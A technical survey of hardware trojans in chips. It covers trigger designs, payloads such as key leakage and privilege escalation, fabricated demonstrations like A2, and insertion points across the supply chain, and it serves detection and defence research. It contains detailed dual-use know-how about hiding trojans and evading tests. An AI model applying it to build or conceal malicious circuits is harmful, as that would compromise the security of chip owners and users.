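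The attacker sets in advance how long the chip must run before a counter-triggered trojan fires, not the date. An ordinary counter loses its count when the power goes off, so a trojan set to fire after 2.3 years would never fire in a chip that its owner switches off every night.

A large fleet brings the first firing forward with a rare-value trigger, but not with a time-based one. Chips that start at the same time fire at the same time. If the payload is denial of service, thousands of machines could stop within moments of each other, which would be far more damaging and far more suspicious than isolated failures.

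Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan, who have studied defenses against trojans in processors, call such triggers "ticking timebombs" and triggers that respond to particular data "cheat codes". Trippel and colleagues quote their view that time bombs offer attackers "the biggest bang for the buck". A time bomb needs very little logic and no particular software, and the attacker doesn't have to know where the chip will end up or be able to reach it. A cheat code works only if somebody can get the data to the chip, which is difficult if the machine has no network connection.

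Waksman and Sethumadhavan proposed regular resets as a defense. Engineers first run the chip for a fixed period and check that it behaves correctly. In use, the owner cuts the power at shorter intervals, so that a counter always returns to zero before it passes the count it reached in the test.

This works if the counter adds the same amount at regular intervals, but a counter could instead advance only when an interrupt (a signal that makes a processor break off its current task) arrives. An hour of real use may contain many more interrupts than an hour of testing, so the counter could reach a value in use that it never reached in the test. The amount a counter adds each time can also vary.

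Imeson, Nejati and colleagues (2016), in *Non-Deterministic Timers for Hardware Trojan Activation*, studied timers with a random component. Such a timer might fire in one interval and not in another of the same length, so a clean test doesn't guarantee that it will stay inactive in the next interval. Resets would also fail against a trigger that responds to aging, because transistor wear remains when the power is off.

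A simulation can reveal a time bomb even if resets keep it from firing, because its counter keeps changing while it waits. Trippel and colleagues define a time bomb as a circuit whose stored value, before it fires, never repeats without a reset and never goes through all its possibilities. Their program, Bomberman, initially treats every group of memory cells in a design as suspect, then clears each group that repeats a value or takes every possible value. They inserted six types of time bomb into each of four open-source designs, including two processors. Bomberman found all of them in simulations of less than a million cycles, with a false positive rate below 1.2%.

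That result is strong, but it has two limits. In one of the processors, the program left 19 suspects, of which only six belonged to the inserted trojans. Three of the others were harmless counters that tracked timeouts and performance. A legitimate counter and a time bomb can behave identically during testing, so an engineer still has to find out what each one is for. The definition also requires digital memory, so it doesn't cover analog designs such as the capacitor-based A2 trojan.

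### Sequences of events

Other sequential triggers respond to events inside the chip rather than to time. Jain and colleagues describe two versions. In one, a counter advances each time a certain condition occurs. In the other, a single occurrence of the condition starts the counter, which then runs by itself.

A trigger can also require events in a strict order, which makes it fire far less often than one that only counts them. If a condition holds in one cycle out of a thousand, a trigger that needs it to occur ten times in total will fire after about 10,000 cycles on average, or 10 microseconds at 1 GHz. If the condition has to hold in ten cycles in a row, the probability is 10⁻³⁰ for any given run of ten, the same as if ten independent conditions this rare had to hold at once.

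The independence assumption is even less safe here than for separate wires. Signals often keep their value for several cycles, so a condition that holds now is much more likely than usual to hold in the next cycle. The true probability that it holds for ten cycles in a row could be many orders of magnitude above 10⁻³⁰.

Triggers that wait for a sequence of events need little hardware, since a few memory cells can record how much of the sequence has occurred. They are also less active than a free-running counter, because the cells change only when one of the events occurs. An attacker who can run a program on the chip or send it data can produce the sequence deliberately, but nobody controls when the trojan fires if the events come from the chip's normal work.

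### External triggers

An external trigger can be as simple as a comparator that checks incoming data against a fixed value. The comparator needs roughly one or two small gates per bit, plus some memory if the value arrives in pieces. While dormant, it leaves much the same trace as a rare-value trigger. On AI chips, the comparator could check a neural network's activations (the intermediate numbers computed from the input) instead of the input itself.

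If the trigger is a particular 64-bit value, an attacker who knows the value can fire the trigger by sending it once. A tester who doesn't know it and tries random inputs has about a 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ chance of matching it with each input, and would need 585 years on average at a billion inputs a second.

The probability under random tests therefore measures only the risk of accidental discovery and is a poor guide to how readily an external trigger will fire. The attacker can reduce that risk with very little effort by choosing a longer value. With 128 bits, even 100,000 chips each receiving a billion random inputs a second would need about 10¹⁷ years to hit the value. Longer tests and larger fleets don't help against such a trigger, and the conflict between staying hidden and firing on time largely disappears.

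A defender learns more by asking who can get data to the circuit. Shakya and colleagues list the trigger of RS232-T1700 as externally controlled, so anyone who can send suitable data to the serial port can fire it at any time. In other systems, software may check, reformat or encrypt data before it reaches the chip, so the attacker's value might not arrive intact.

Trippel and colleagues argue that cheat codes need large circuits to stay hidden during design verification, and that physical measurements of the finished chip could reveal those circuits. This argument is more convincing for long sequences, which need memory, than for a single value. A 128-bit comparator takes at most a few hundred gates, a tiny fraction of a modern processor.

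### Temperature and other physical conditions

A trigger can also respond to a physical quantity, such as temperature or supply voltage. *Remote Activation of Hardware Trojans via a Covert Temperature Channel* (Dash, Perkins and Gerdes, 2015) describes a trigger that an attacker could fire over a network. The attacker sends a server enough requests to heat its processor. A nearby chip contains a sensor and a switch that turns on the payload above a set temperature. This is an external trigger because the attacker causes the heat, even though no special data reaches the infected chip.

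To test this idea, Dash and colleagues placed thermometers at four points inside a desktop computer and alternated an hour of full load with an hour of idling. The temperature rose by at least 1°C at every point, and by more near the processor, peaking after about 25 minutes of full load. They tested the trigger itself only in simulation, where the sensor drew about 56 billionths of a watt, too little to show up in the power measurements of the time.

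Process variation usually helps attackers by masking their trojans, but it made this trojan's temperature sensor less accurate. In the simulations, the voltage at which transistors switch varied between chips with a standard deviation of about 46 millivolts. The sensor's output changes by about 10 millivolts per degree, so an error of that size corresponds to more than 4°C, several times the smallest rise that Dash and colleagues measured in the computer. They had to add circuitry to compensate.

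The attacker also needs a steady room temperature and a server that seldom runs at full load for long. Dash and colleagues consider both realistic for data centers, where many servers are underused. But low load is a poor assumption for a chip that trains AI models, since training can keep it busy for weeks. A trigger set to fire at full load would then go off during normal work, outside the attacker's control.

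### Haider and colleagues' four parameters

Activation probability describes only one aspect of how well a trojan hides. Haider and colleagues describe digital trojans by four other parameters:

- *d*, the trigger signal dimension, is the number of wires that together tell the payload to act.
- *t*, the payload propagation delay, is the largest number of clock cycles between the trigger and a visible effect at the output.
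- *α*, the implicit behavior factor, is the probability that the output looks normal even though the trojan has fired.
- *l*, the trigger signal locality, is the greatest distance between any two of the *d* wires, measured in layers of logic.

The first parameter, *d*, counts the wires that carry the trigger's result to the payload, not the wires the trigger monitors. The AND gate in the encryption chip monitors eight wires but sends its result to the multiplexer over one, so *d* = 1. A search for a single wire that never changes could find that trojan. If the payload acts only on a particular combination of values on two wires, each wire can change constantly during tests, and the same search finds nothing.

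Haider and colleagues illustrate *α* with a circuit that adds two bits. Their trojan fires when the bits are equal and outputs the second bit in place of the sum digit, which should be 0. The output is wrong when both bits are 1 but still correct when both are 0, so the trojan goes unnoticed in half the cases in which it fires, and *α* = 0.5. A high *α* helps a trojan escape detection if it fires during a test, but it also means that the payload will often have no effect later.

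A trojan's parameters don't always have a single value. For example, a counter can be described as firing when it reaches its final value, or as firing ten cycles earlier with a delay of ten cycles, since nothing can stop it in between. Haider and colleagues therefore allow a trojan to have several sets of values.

They then scored 40 trojans from Trust-Hub, and all 40 had *d* = 1. In principle, *d* can be as large as the number of wires in the circuit, and the number of possible trojans grows exponentially with that number. Haider and colleagues conclude that the public benchmarks represent only a small fraction of possible trojans, and that a detection tool that finds all of the benchmark trojans may still miss most of what an attacker could design.

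The conclusion about detection tools is sound, but the number of possible trojan designs is a poor guide to the threat, because many of them would be useless to an attacker. Haider and colleagues' main example is a counter-based trojan whose *d* increases with the size of its register. The register needs about as many memory cells as there are cycles before the trojan fires, and they admit that this makes it "somewhat contrived". At 1 GHz, a delay of one second would need about a billion memory cells, whereas an ordinary counter would need about 30.

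More modest designs are a better reason to distrust the benchmarks, because the trojan that other researchers used to evade VeriTrust and FANCI had a *d* of only 2.

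## What payloads have done in working demonstrations

Researchers have tested payloads by fabricating infected chips, loading infected designs onto FPGAs (reconfigurable chips) and simulating circuits in detail. These tests are needed because calculation can establish how rarely a trigger fires but not whether its payload works. Fabricated chips provide the strongest evidence, since the trojan has to work despite real heat, noise and process variation. Researchers have demonstrated leakage and privilege escalation much more thoroughly than denial of service and degradation.

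### Leakage through power draw

A chip's power draw depends slightly on the data it is processing, and a trojan can make the draw depend on a secret. In *MOLES*, Lin, Burleson and Paar (2009) designed such a trojan with fewer than 50 gates and embedded it in a circuit for AES, the standard encryption method. They tested it only in simulation, using a predictive model of 45-nanometer transistors.

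The trojan spreads each bit of the key over many clock cycles according to a code that the attacker knows, a technique called spread spectrum. In any single cycle, the signal is weaker than the chip's electrical noise, so a tester is unlikely to notice it. When the attacker uses the code to combine measurements from all the cycles, the signal adds up and the noise mostly cancels out.

The channel is slow because the receiver must average many cycles to recover each bit. Averaging N cycles reduces random noise by a factor of √N. If the signal's strength is a fraction r of the noise, it therefore takes (5/r)² cycles to make the signal five times as strong as the remaining noise. If r is 1/1,000 (an illustrative figure, not one from *MOLES*), each bit takes 25 million cycles, or 25 milliseconds at 1 GHz. At that rate, a 128-bit AES key would take 3.2 seconds to leak, and a gigabyte of data would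 take more than six years. A signal one-tenth as strong would take a hundred times as long.

A slow channel is enough to leak a key, because a key is short and can decrypt far more data than the channel could carry. An attacker who has recorded encrypted traffic can decrypt all of it once he has the 128-bit key. He can still recover the key if he misreads a few bits. If exactly three are wrong, there are 341,376 possible corrections, and a computer can quickly try each one on a piece of the recorded traffic.

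*Hardware Trojan attacks on voltage scaling-based side-channel attack countermeasure* reports measurements of two trojans in an encryption circuit that varies its supply voltage to disguise its power draw. An attacker needed about 270 recordings of the power draw to recover an 8-bit key from the trojan that leaks one bit at a time, and about 150 from the one that leaks all the bits at once. Real keys are at least 16 times as long. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2021) later described trojans of the *MOLES* type, previously simulated, in a fabricated 65-nanometer chip with four encryption cores.

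*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) criticizes an early example of these leaks, which used about 100 gates, because it is always on and the attacker needs physical access to the chip to measure its power draw.

### Leakage through a radio signal

If the chip has a radio transmitter, the attacker only has to be within range. *Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs* (Liu, Jin and Makris, 2013) demonstrated a leak of this kind in silicon. *Silicon Demonstration of Hardware Trojan Design and Detection in Wireless Cryptographic ICs* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2017) extended the work to two trojans. The host chip encrypts data with AES and transmits the ciphertext by ultra-wideband radio. TSMC made 40 of these chips for the experiments.

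The trojans hide the key in small variations of the transmission power. Each 128-bit block of ciphertext carries the complete 128-bit key, so the hidden channel is as fast as the legitimate one. The trojan can leak only one hidden bit for each bit that the chip transmits, but this limit hardly matters for a key, because every block repeats it and an attacker who misreads a bit can wait for the next block. Measurements and simulations showed that the attack works despite noise in the radio channel and the test equipment.

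The infected chips stayed within the transmission limits that allow for process variation, and Liu and colleagues conclude that production tests of the digital and analog parts could not detect the trojans. However, the leaked data must have a regular structure for the attacker to decode it, according to a summary of the research grant on Grantome, a database of grants. Statistical analysis of many measurements can detect that structure. The chips therefore support only the conclusion that such a trojan can pass the tests a chip maker would normally run.

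The manufacturing process, with a minimum feature size of 0.35 micrometers, was already about two decades old. This probably doesn't seriously weaken the demonstration, because the trojans exploit the tolerance in the radio signal, which newer transmitters also need.

A trojan in a transmitter can also exploit error correction, which lets a receiver repair a limited amount of damage from noise. Within that limit, the trojan can disturb the signal without spoiling the message. Subramani, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Demonstrating and Mitigating the Risk of an FEC-Based Hardware Trojan*, put such a trojan in the error-correction block of a Wi-Fi transceiver.

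### Leakage without a leaking circuit

Some buyers send encryption chips to a certification lab, which may measure the power draw and inspect the netlist. In *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations*, Ghandali, Moos and colleagues (2019) argue that such a lab would probably spot a *MOLES*-type trojan by its extra circuitry. They built a trojan that has no separate circuit for leaking and shows no leak under normal conditions.

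Ghandali and colleagues put their trojan in a circuit for PRESENT, a cipher for small devices. The circuit was protected by masking, which splits each secret value into random-looking shares, in this case three. No part of the circuit handles all three, so an attacker can't learn the secret from the average power draw. This works only if the shares are evenly distributed, and the trojan upsets that distribution with signal paths that the researchers deliberately made slower.

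At clock speeds within its specification, the chip encrypts correctly and doesn't leak the key. Somewhat above that, signals on the slow paths arrive after the clock cycle ends, and the chip makes errors. At a still higher speed, the errors cancel each other out, so the output is correct again, but the masking no longer works and the power draw reveals the key. Lowering the supply voltage can have the same effect, so the trigger is external.

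Measurements on chips made in 90-nanometer and 65-nanometer processes confirmed both the normal and the leaking behavior. *The First Thorough Side-Channel Hardware Trojan* (Ender, Ghandali and colleagues, 2017) had presented a version that neither adds nor removes a gate, but the fabricated chips needed a few extra cells, which took up less than 0.5% of the cipher's area. The attacker must have the device in hand to change its clock speed and measure its power draw.

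An attacker can also weaken encryption by changing the doping of existing transistors to fix a gate's input permanently at 0 or 1. Ghandali and colleagues mention an earlier trojan that did this in a random number generator. It needs no hidden channel, because a key from a less random generator is easier to guess.

Yang and colleagues point out that doping trojans can hardly have a complex trigger, because the attacker can only alter existing gates, so ordinary tests are more likely to expose them. That risk is lower in a random number generator, whose output is unpredictable anyway. Microscopy can reveal the altered gates, but Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that it costs 16 times as much as inspecting only the metal wiring.

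### Privilege escalation in the Illinois Malicious Processor

Privilege escalation can give an attacker control of the whole machine rather than the single secret obtained from a leak. *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (King, Tucek and colleagues, 2008) describes the Illinois Malicious Processors, which are modified versions of Leon3, an open-source processor. They ran on an FPGA at 40 MHz, with Linux and ordinary peripherals such as a network port.

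One version of the trojan adds 959 gates to a processor design of about 1.8 million, an increase of 0.05%. A program without special rights triggers it by sending a particular sequence of bytes through the processor. The processor then stops enforcing memory protection, and the program can give itself administrator rights.

Another version adds 1,341 gates, or 0.08%, and has a hidden operating mode. The attacker sends the machine a network packet, which the operating system reads and then discards. Reading the packet causes the processor to load hidden code from it. From then on, the machine accepts a password of the attacker's choice for any account. King and colleagues ran this attack and the previous one on the FPGA. They also designed a service that collects users' passwords and sends them over the network, but tested it only in simulation.

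This work is significant because so little of the attack is in the hardware. King and colleagues contrast their design with an earlier IBM trojan, which took 406 gates in simulation and could only leak RSA encryption keys. Their own circuits only give an attacker access. The harm comes from software that the attacker can write later and replace whenever the target changes. However, the attacker has to get a program or a packet to the machine.

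King and colleagues also measured how much the hidden mode slows the machine. An intruder who logged in with the real administrator password and stole the password file slowed the test programs by 1.32% on average. An intruder who used the backdoor and then switched it off slowed them by 1.34%, so nearly all of the delay came from the theft. Leaving the backdoor active throughout slowed the programs by 13.0%, enough for an attentive owner to notice. The hidden code took up part of the processor's caches, which held only 4 and 8 kilobytes, so the slowdown would presumably be smaller on a processor with larger caches.

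### A privilege bit flipped by stored charge

Yang and colleagues showed that privilege escalation could take far less hardware. Their A2 trojan uses the capacitor-based trigger that gains charge whenever a nearby wire switches. They put it into the OR1200, another open-source processor, and had the design fabricated in a 65-nanometer process. The payload sets the bit that records whether the processor is running an ordinary program or the operating system. They report that the trojan takes up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. The trigger measures 6.4 by 2 micrometers on a 2.1-square-millimeter chip, or about 0.0006% of the area.

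An ordinary program fires the trigger by making the wire switch rapidly. This flipped the privilege bit on all ten chips that Yang and colleagues tested, at each of six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. With only ten chips, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at a confidence level of 95%, but the result shows that the trojan does not depend on the peculiarities of a single chip.

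In measurements of copies outside the processor, two versions of the trigger, made from different types of transistor, fired after the wire had switched an average of about 7 to 14 times, close to the simulated figures. After the wire stopped switching, the trigger stayed active for about 1 microsecond in one version and 5 in the other. Because of process variation, the 1-microsecond version failed to fire on two of the ten chips at one of the slower switching rates.

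None of five benchmark programs, each from a different category of a standard suite, set off the trojan at any of the six temperatures. That is encouraging for an attacker, but five programs are only a small part of what a processor might run over several years. An accidental firing might also go unnoticed, because most software runs the same way with or without extra rights, so a test program would have to check the privilege bit directly.

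The trojan barely affected the chip's power use or timing. The processor drew 16.6 to 23.7 milliwatts while running the benchmarks, and its draw during the attack was within that range. According to simulations, the trigger accounts for at most half a microwatt, less than the variation between repeated measurements. It slows the wire it monitors by about 1.2 picoseconds in a 4,000-picosecond clock cycle.

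Yang and colleagues conclude that defenses based on power or temperature are very unlikely to find such a trojan, and they suggest monitoring the chip's behavior during use instead. Ghandali and colleagues see a possible weakness, because the program that fires the trojan has to cause unusually rapid switching, which a defender could look for.

### Denial of service

Researchers have paid less attention to payloads that stop a chip, probably because they are less challenging. King and colleagues mention a chip that fails after two years of operation as an example of an attack that would be easy to build. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) includes making a chip inoperable among the payloads that earlier work has demonstrated. Most of the detailed measurements, however, come from trojans with other aims.

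The A2 chips provide some indirect evidence that a trojan could halt or crash a processor. They contained another trojan with a two-stage trigger, which changed an otherwise unused bit in a processor register and also worked on all ten chips at all six temperatures. The mechanism can therefore change bits unrelated to privileges, and many bits in a processor would halt or crash it if they had the wrong value.

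How long the stop lasts depends on what the payload changes. A payload that holds a wire at the wrong value works only while the trigger is active. If an A2-type trojan halted the processor this way, it would also halt the program firing the trigger, so the trigger's charge would leak away within microseconds and the processor might resume. A change to a stored value lasts until software overwrites it or someone restarts the machine. Only physical damage, such as severe transistor wear, persists after a restart.

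A trojan can also stop either part of a chip or all of it. If it disables one of several identical arithmetic units, the chip may keep working at a lower speed, and its owner may mistake the fault for an ordinary defect. Halting the clock would stop the whole chip at once, and the owner could not overlook it. Stopping the whole chip permanently does the most immediate damage, but it also leaves the owner with a dead chip to investigate and a reason to inspect others from the same batch.

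Altered doping could permanently disable part of a chip, but manufacturing tests that cover the altered gate would find the fault. The attacker therefore needs either a trigger that activates after testing or wear that gradually causes the fault.

### Degradation by delay and wear

Degradation needs no added logic, because the attacker can thin a wire, slow down a path or make transistors wear out faster. To see how such changes become errors, it helps to know why chips slow down with age. Surabhi, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging*, explain that electric fields create small defects in a transistor during use. These raise its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it switches on. As an approximation, they give a formula in which a transistor's delay increases as the gap between the supply voltage V and the threshold voltage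 Vₜ shrinks:

delay ∝ 1 / (V − Vₜ)²

Suppose aging raises the threshold from 0.400 to 0.425 volts. According to the formula, delay increases by about 9% at a supply voltage of 1 volt and by about 19% at 0.7 volts. The same wear can therefore be harmless at one voltage and cause trouble at a lower one, and modern chips often lower their supply voltage to save power.

A signal path causes errors once its delay exceeds the length of a clock cycle, so chip makers leave a safety margin. In Surabhi and colleagues' simulations of 45-nanometer circuits, aging produced errors at the output only when the clock also ran too fast. An attacker who wanted a chip to fail early would have to accelerate the wear considerably or use up the margin another way, such as by slowing down a path.

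Yang and colleagues describe a proposal to make chips wear out faster by altering the manufacturing process. The change would affect entire chips, some more than others, because wear varies randomly, as other properties do. A defender would have to destroy and measure many chips to find the cause. Its proposers worked out the theory but never built an infected chip. No measurement shows how precisely an attacker could time the failure, or whether the altered chips would pass the stress tests that some makers run before shipping.

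The evidence is stronger for payloads that add delay. Ghandali and colleagues cite an earlier design that slows a rarely used path in a multiplier, so the multiplier gives a wrong product for only a very few inputs, as with a rare-value trigger. Using their own manufactured encryption chips, they showed that an attacker can slow selected paths so that these fail before others when the clock speeds up. Those chips leak a key, but the mechanism would also produce wrong results.

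Wrong results can also serve different purposes. The designers of the multiplier trojan used it to attack a key-exchange protocol, in which a wrong product can reveal information about a secret key. Yang and colleagues mention a comparable trojan that causes errors when the supply voltage dips, also to recover a key. Classified by what the attacker gains, both are leakage. The same faulty multiplier would be classified as degradation in a machine that does scientific calculations.

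### The chips used in demonstrations and their designers' advantages

The hosts in these experiments are small. Yang and colleagues put their processor at about 100,000 gates, and the processor King and colleagues modified has 1.8 million. The ciphers are smaller still. Results from these hosts alone do not establish that the same attack would succeed in a modern processor.

A trojan of 1,341 gates would be an even smaller fraction of a large chip, and its power draw would be harder to detect. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but they expect that an attack like theirs would be easier to build into the processors of ordinary computers, which offer more wires to choose from, and harder to detect there. They foresee one difficulty because these processors contain several copies of many units. A program can't easily control which copy does its work, so the trojan might have to monitor all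 of them or fire only some of the time.

The researchers also had advantages that a real attacker might lack. King and colleagues edited readable source code. Yang and colleagues chose their processor and synthesized the design themselves, so they knew what each wire was for, whereas a foundry would work from the layout of someone else's chip. Yang's team did identify the privilege bit in a netlist without meaningful names, which suggests that an attacker could do without some of this knowledge, at least on a small open-source processor.

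These experiments provide no evidence of how often anyone tries to insert a trojan. King and colleagues expect governments and organized crime to use malicious processors if the attacks are valuable enough. To show that tampering with products is feasible, they cite cases such as iPods that Apple shipped with a virus and typewriters that Russian agents modified to copy documents. They acknowledge that none of their examples involved a malicious circuit.

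### The four payloads compared

The payloads differ in the circuitry they need, the signs they give before activation, and what the attacker has to do afterwards.

| Payload | Added circuitry in the designs discussed | Signs before activation | Contact with the chip afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | None to 406 gates | A faint signal if the trojan is always on; otherwise little | Needed to receive the secret |
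| Privilege escalation | One analog gate to 1,341 digital gates | Very few | Needed to make use of the extra rights |
| Denial of service | Depends mainly on the trigger | Those of the trigger | Not needed |
| Degradation | None, or a few cells | Slower paths or altered transistors | Not needed |

A trojan's size depends more on its trigger than on its payload. Yang and colleagues compare three trojans that all raise a program's privileges. The smallest earlier digital design takes 25 gates, but fires after only two rare events in a row. A digital imitation of their own analog trojan, with a counter in place of the capacitor, takes 91 cells, while the analog version needs as little as one gate. Most of the circuitry in a well-hidden digital trojan therefore goes to hiding it, whatever the payload.

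Attackers used to have to choose between a small trojan and one that stayed inactive during testing. In presenting A2, Yang and colleagues explain that physical inspection catches trojans made large by complex triggers, while testing catches small ones that are always on. Trippel and colleagues consider a trigger ideal if it is small, hard to fire by accident and easy for the attacker to fire, and they count A2 among the few designs that combine all three. Because A2 exists, the size of a payload is a poor guide to whether a defender would find it.

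An attacker can also make a larger trojan harder to detect while it is dormant. Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, designed a trojan that could evade advanced side-channel tests while dormant by using power gating, a standard method of cutting the supply to idle parts of a chip. Power gating can't hide an always-on leak or a slowed path. Jin, Maliuk and Makris, in *Post-Deployment Trust Evaluation in Wireless Cryptographic ICs*, note that tests after manufacture can't detect dormant trojans that become active in the field, and propose to keep checking chips during use.

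For a defender, the most useful difference between payloads may be whether the attacker needs access to the chip once it is in use. A leak through power draw requires someone near the chip with measuring equipment, and a radio leak requires a receiver within range. Privilege escalation requires a way to run a program on the machine or send it data, and usually a way to get the results out. Guards and network restrictions can therefore block these payloads even if nobody has found the trojan. They don't protect against a counter that halts the chip, or against transistors that wear out early, because neither needs further action from the attacker.

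## Where trojans can enter: insertion trials and estimates of effort

A real attacker, unlike the researchers who built A2 and the Illinois Malicious Processors, may have access to only one of the companies that handle a chip, and can then change only what that company receives. The insertion phase therefore limits which trojans are practical and determines which checks they still have to pass.

| Phase | What the intruder sees | What the intruder can change | Practical triggers and payloads | Later checks that could catch it |
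|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The chip's purpose, but no circuit | Written requirements | External trigger or always-on; leakage or privilege escalation presented as a feature | Review by someone who questions the requirement |
| Bought-in blocks and RTL | A vendor sees its own block; an employee sees readable code | Any digital logic | Any digital trigger; all four payloads | Code review, simulation, formal proofs |
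| Design software and cell libraries | Software sees the whole design; a library supplier sees its own cells | Logic during translation, or the inside of a cell | Rare-value or sequential; mostly payloads that need little knowledge of the chip | Comparison of netlist and RTL with other software; inspection of the cells |
| Netlist | Every gate, with few meaningful names | Gates and connections | Any digital trigger; all four payloads | Comparison with the RTL |
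| Layout and masks | The complete geometry, but no explanation of it | Empty space, existing cells, wires, doping | Digital and analog triggers; all four payloads | Microscope images, measurements of power and delay |
| Testing | Finished chips, test inputs and expected results | Test results, and almost never the circuit | None of its own | A second test by another company |
| Packaging and assembly | Finished chips and their pins | The package, or the whole chip by a swap | External trigger by radio; any payload in a swapped chip | Inspection of the package, identity checks |

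### Specification, bought-in blocks and RTL

An intruder who edits the specification cannot build a trigger from a few carefully chosen rare signals, because there are no wires to monitor yet. The practical option is to add a feature with an innocent name, like the "diagnostic mode" with unencrypted output. Engineers would build it in good faith, and it would pass every later test because it works as specified. But because the change is written in plain language, anyone who reads the document could ask what the feature is for. Sisejkovic and colleagues assume an honest specification, so they leave this case out.

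At the RTL stage, an employee can read the whole design and add any digital logic. The vendor of a bought-in block sees much less, and may not know which chip the block will end up in. That matters little if the block handles the secret itself, since the vendor of an encryption block, for example, doesn't need to see the rest of the chip to leak the key.

The buyer's checks can miss a trojan. *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness* points out that ordinary verification mainly tests a block's intended uses, so it is poor at finding deliberately hidden functions. Shakya and colleagues report that most bought-in blocks arrive encrypted or as finished layout, so the buyer cannot read the code and can only use them as black boxes. They also warn that a trojan might satisfy every property that a formal proof checks.

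*Tapeout of a RISC-V crypto chip with hardware trojans* (Hepp and Sigl, 2021) examines what the team that assembles a design would notice. Hepp and Sigl built four trojans into a microcontroller and sent it for manufacture, a step called tape-out, in September 2020. The chip uses RISC-V, an open instruction set, and has extra circuits for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. One trojan denies service, and another transmits arbitrary information to an outside observer through a side channel.

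For each trojan, Hepp and Sigl estimated whether the team could find it with its design tools or in simulation. Some were easy to detect from the tools' warnings. Other, more powerful trojans changed the order in which the processor ran its software and caused little disturbance. However, they work only if somebody also secretly alters the program code, so the attacker needs a second point of entry.

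These estimates come from people who knew where the trojans were. A team with no reason for suspicion would presumably do worse, especially if the relevant warning appeared among many harmless ones. According to a press release on idw, a German science news service, Sigl's team also planned to test the finished chip for several months and then photograph each layer as they took it apart.

### Design software, cell libraries and netlists

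Corrupted design software can access every design that passes through it, but it has to automatically find a suitable place for the trojan in circuits its author has never seen. Sisejkovic and colleagues extend this point to all the software involved, even the text editor in which engineers write their code. A chip's owner can check a synthesis program by equivalence checking, which uses another program to prove that the netlist computes the same functions as the RTL. The check is more reassuring if the two programs come from different companies.

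Equivalence checking assumes that each standard cell behaves correctly, so it can miss a trojan inside one. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (July 2026) describes trojans that exploit this by sitting entirely inside cells. They fire after a chosen sequence of rare input values, and the cell otherwise behaves normally.

The study used four open designs of 1,990 to 160,756 gates and a 45-nanometer cell library, but no manufactured chips. With 20 infected cells, the smallest design grew by 3.63% and drew 2.97% more power, while the largest, an AES circuit, grew by 0.05% and drew 0.04% more. None of the detection methods found a trojan. They included up to 100,000 random tests, two methods that generate tests for rare signals, two based on machine learning, and equivalence checking.

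That result is less serious than it sounds, because most of these methods examine the netlist, and the infected and clean netlists are identical by design, so those methods could not have detected the trojans. No method in the trial examined the inside of the cells. The published figures imply that each infected cell grew by roughly the area of four to nine average gates, which should be easy to see when comparing its layout with that of a normal cell.

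It is also unclear who could carry out this attack. A library defines types of cell, and a design may use each type thousands of times, so a supplier who altered one type would normally alter every copy. The attack in the study infects only 10 or 20 copies, chosen by analyzing a netlist that doesn't exist until the library has been delivered and used. Someone at the foundry could choose them more easily than a library supplier could. The study names both as possible attackers, and it gives good reason to check the cells themselves.

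An intruder who has the netlist can see every gate but has to work out what most of them do, and software can do part of this work. *REPQC* (2024) presents a program that finds the hashing circuit in an accelerator for post-quantum cryptography and uses it to locate secret data nearby. The paper argues that two parties in the supply chain could then insert a trojan that leaks the data.

A chip's large size may help an intruder. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, note that industrial chips have hundreds of thousands to millions of internal connections, far more than the public test circuits. They generated trojan-like structures in netlists of that size, and leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them. These structures leave the chip's function unchanged, so the result doesn't establish that a working trojan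 would be as hard to find. An owner who has kept the RTL can still compare it with the netlist.

### Insertion into a finished layout

The most detailed measurements come from a trial of insertion at the foundry. In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini assume the attacker is a single rogue employee who can recognize an encryption circuit in a customer's layout but doesn't understand the rest of the chip. Acting as the customer, they designed a 65-nanometer chip with two AES cores and two cores for the smaller cipher PRESENT, all densely packed to leave little room. They then took the attacker's role and used commercial design software to add a trojan to each core in the finished layout.

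The trojan leaks the key through the chip's power draw, two bits at a time, using four levels of consumption. It is nearly always-on because it starts whenever the core finishes an encryption. Waiting until then keeps the core's own activity from masking the signal.

The attack took 1 hour and 11 minutes of computing time: 17 minutes to recover the netlist, 48 to estimate the chip's clock speed and power draw, and 6 to insert all four trojans. The original layout had taken 5 hours and 9 minutes to produce. Rebuilding the whole layout with the trojans in it would have taken more than six hours by one of the paper's figures and more than seven by another.

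The 71 minutes exclude the search for the wires that carry the key, which may be the longest part of the job. Perez and Pagliarini did not time this search because it depends too much on the attacker's skill. The figure also seems to exclude designing the trojan, although they suggest that an attacker could keep ready-made designs for well-known circuits.

All 25 chips that Perez and Pagliarini tested worked normally, and the trojans leaked correctly on every one. The conditions were favorable, since only one core was on at a time and the test read only the first eight bits of a key. They also altered the layout before the foundry received it, so the trial shows that the attack is technically possible in the time available, but not that an employee could get a changed file past colleagues.

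The trojans went into empty space, so the cores did not grow. In the layouts that Perez and Pagliarini analyzed before building the chip, the share of occupied space rose by 1 to 3 percentage points in the densely packed AES cores and by 11 to 12 points in the PRESENT cores. Idle power rose by 0.4% in the fast AES core but by 26% in the tiny, slow PRESENT core. In a large chip with many other circuits, the percentages would be much smaller.

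Crowding in the fast AES core forced the software to scatter the trojan's cells among the remaining gaps, and the steps in the power draw were about 60 microamps instead of the planned 200. The four levels could still be told apart on any single chip.

Testing a chip's outputs can't detect this trojan, because it never changes them. Perez and Pagliarini accept that advanced power analysis could find it, since the power draw fluctuates after every encryption. They say taking the chip apart would probably find it too, but that the industry doesn't routinely do this to look for trojans.

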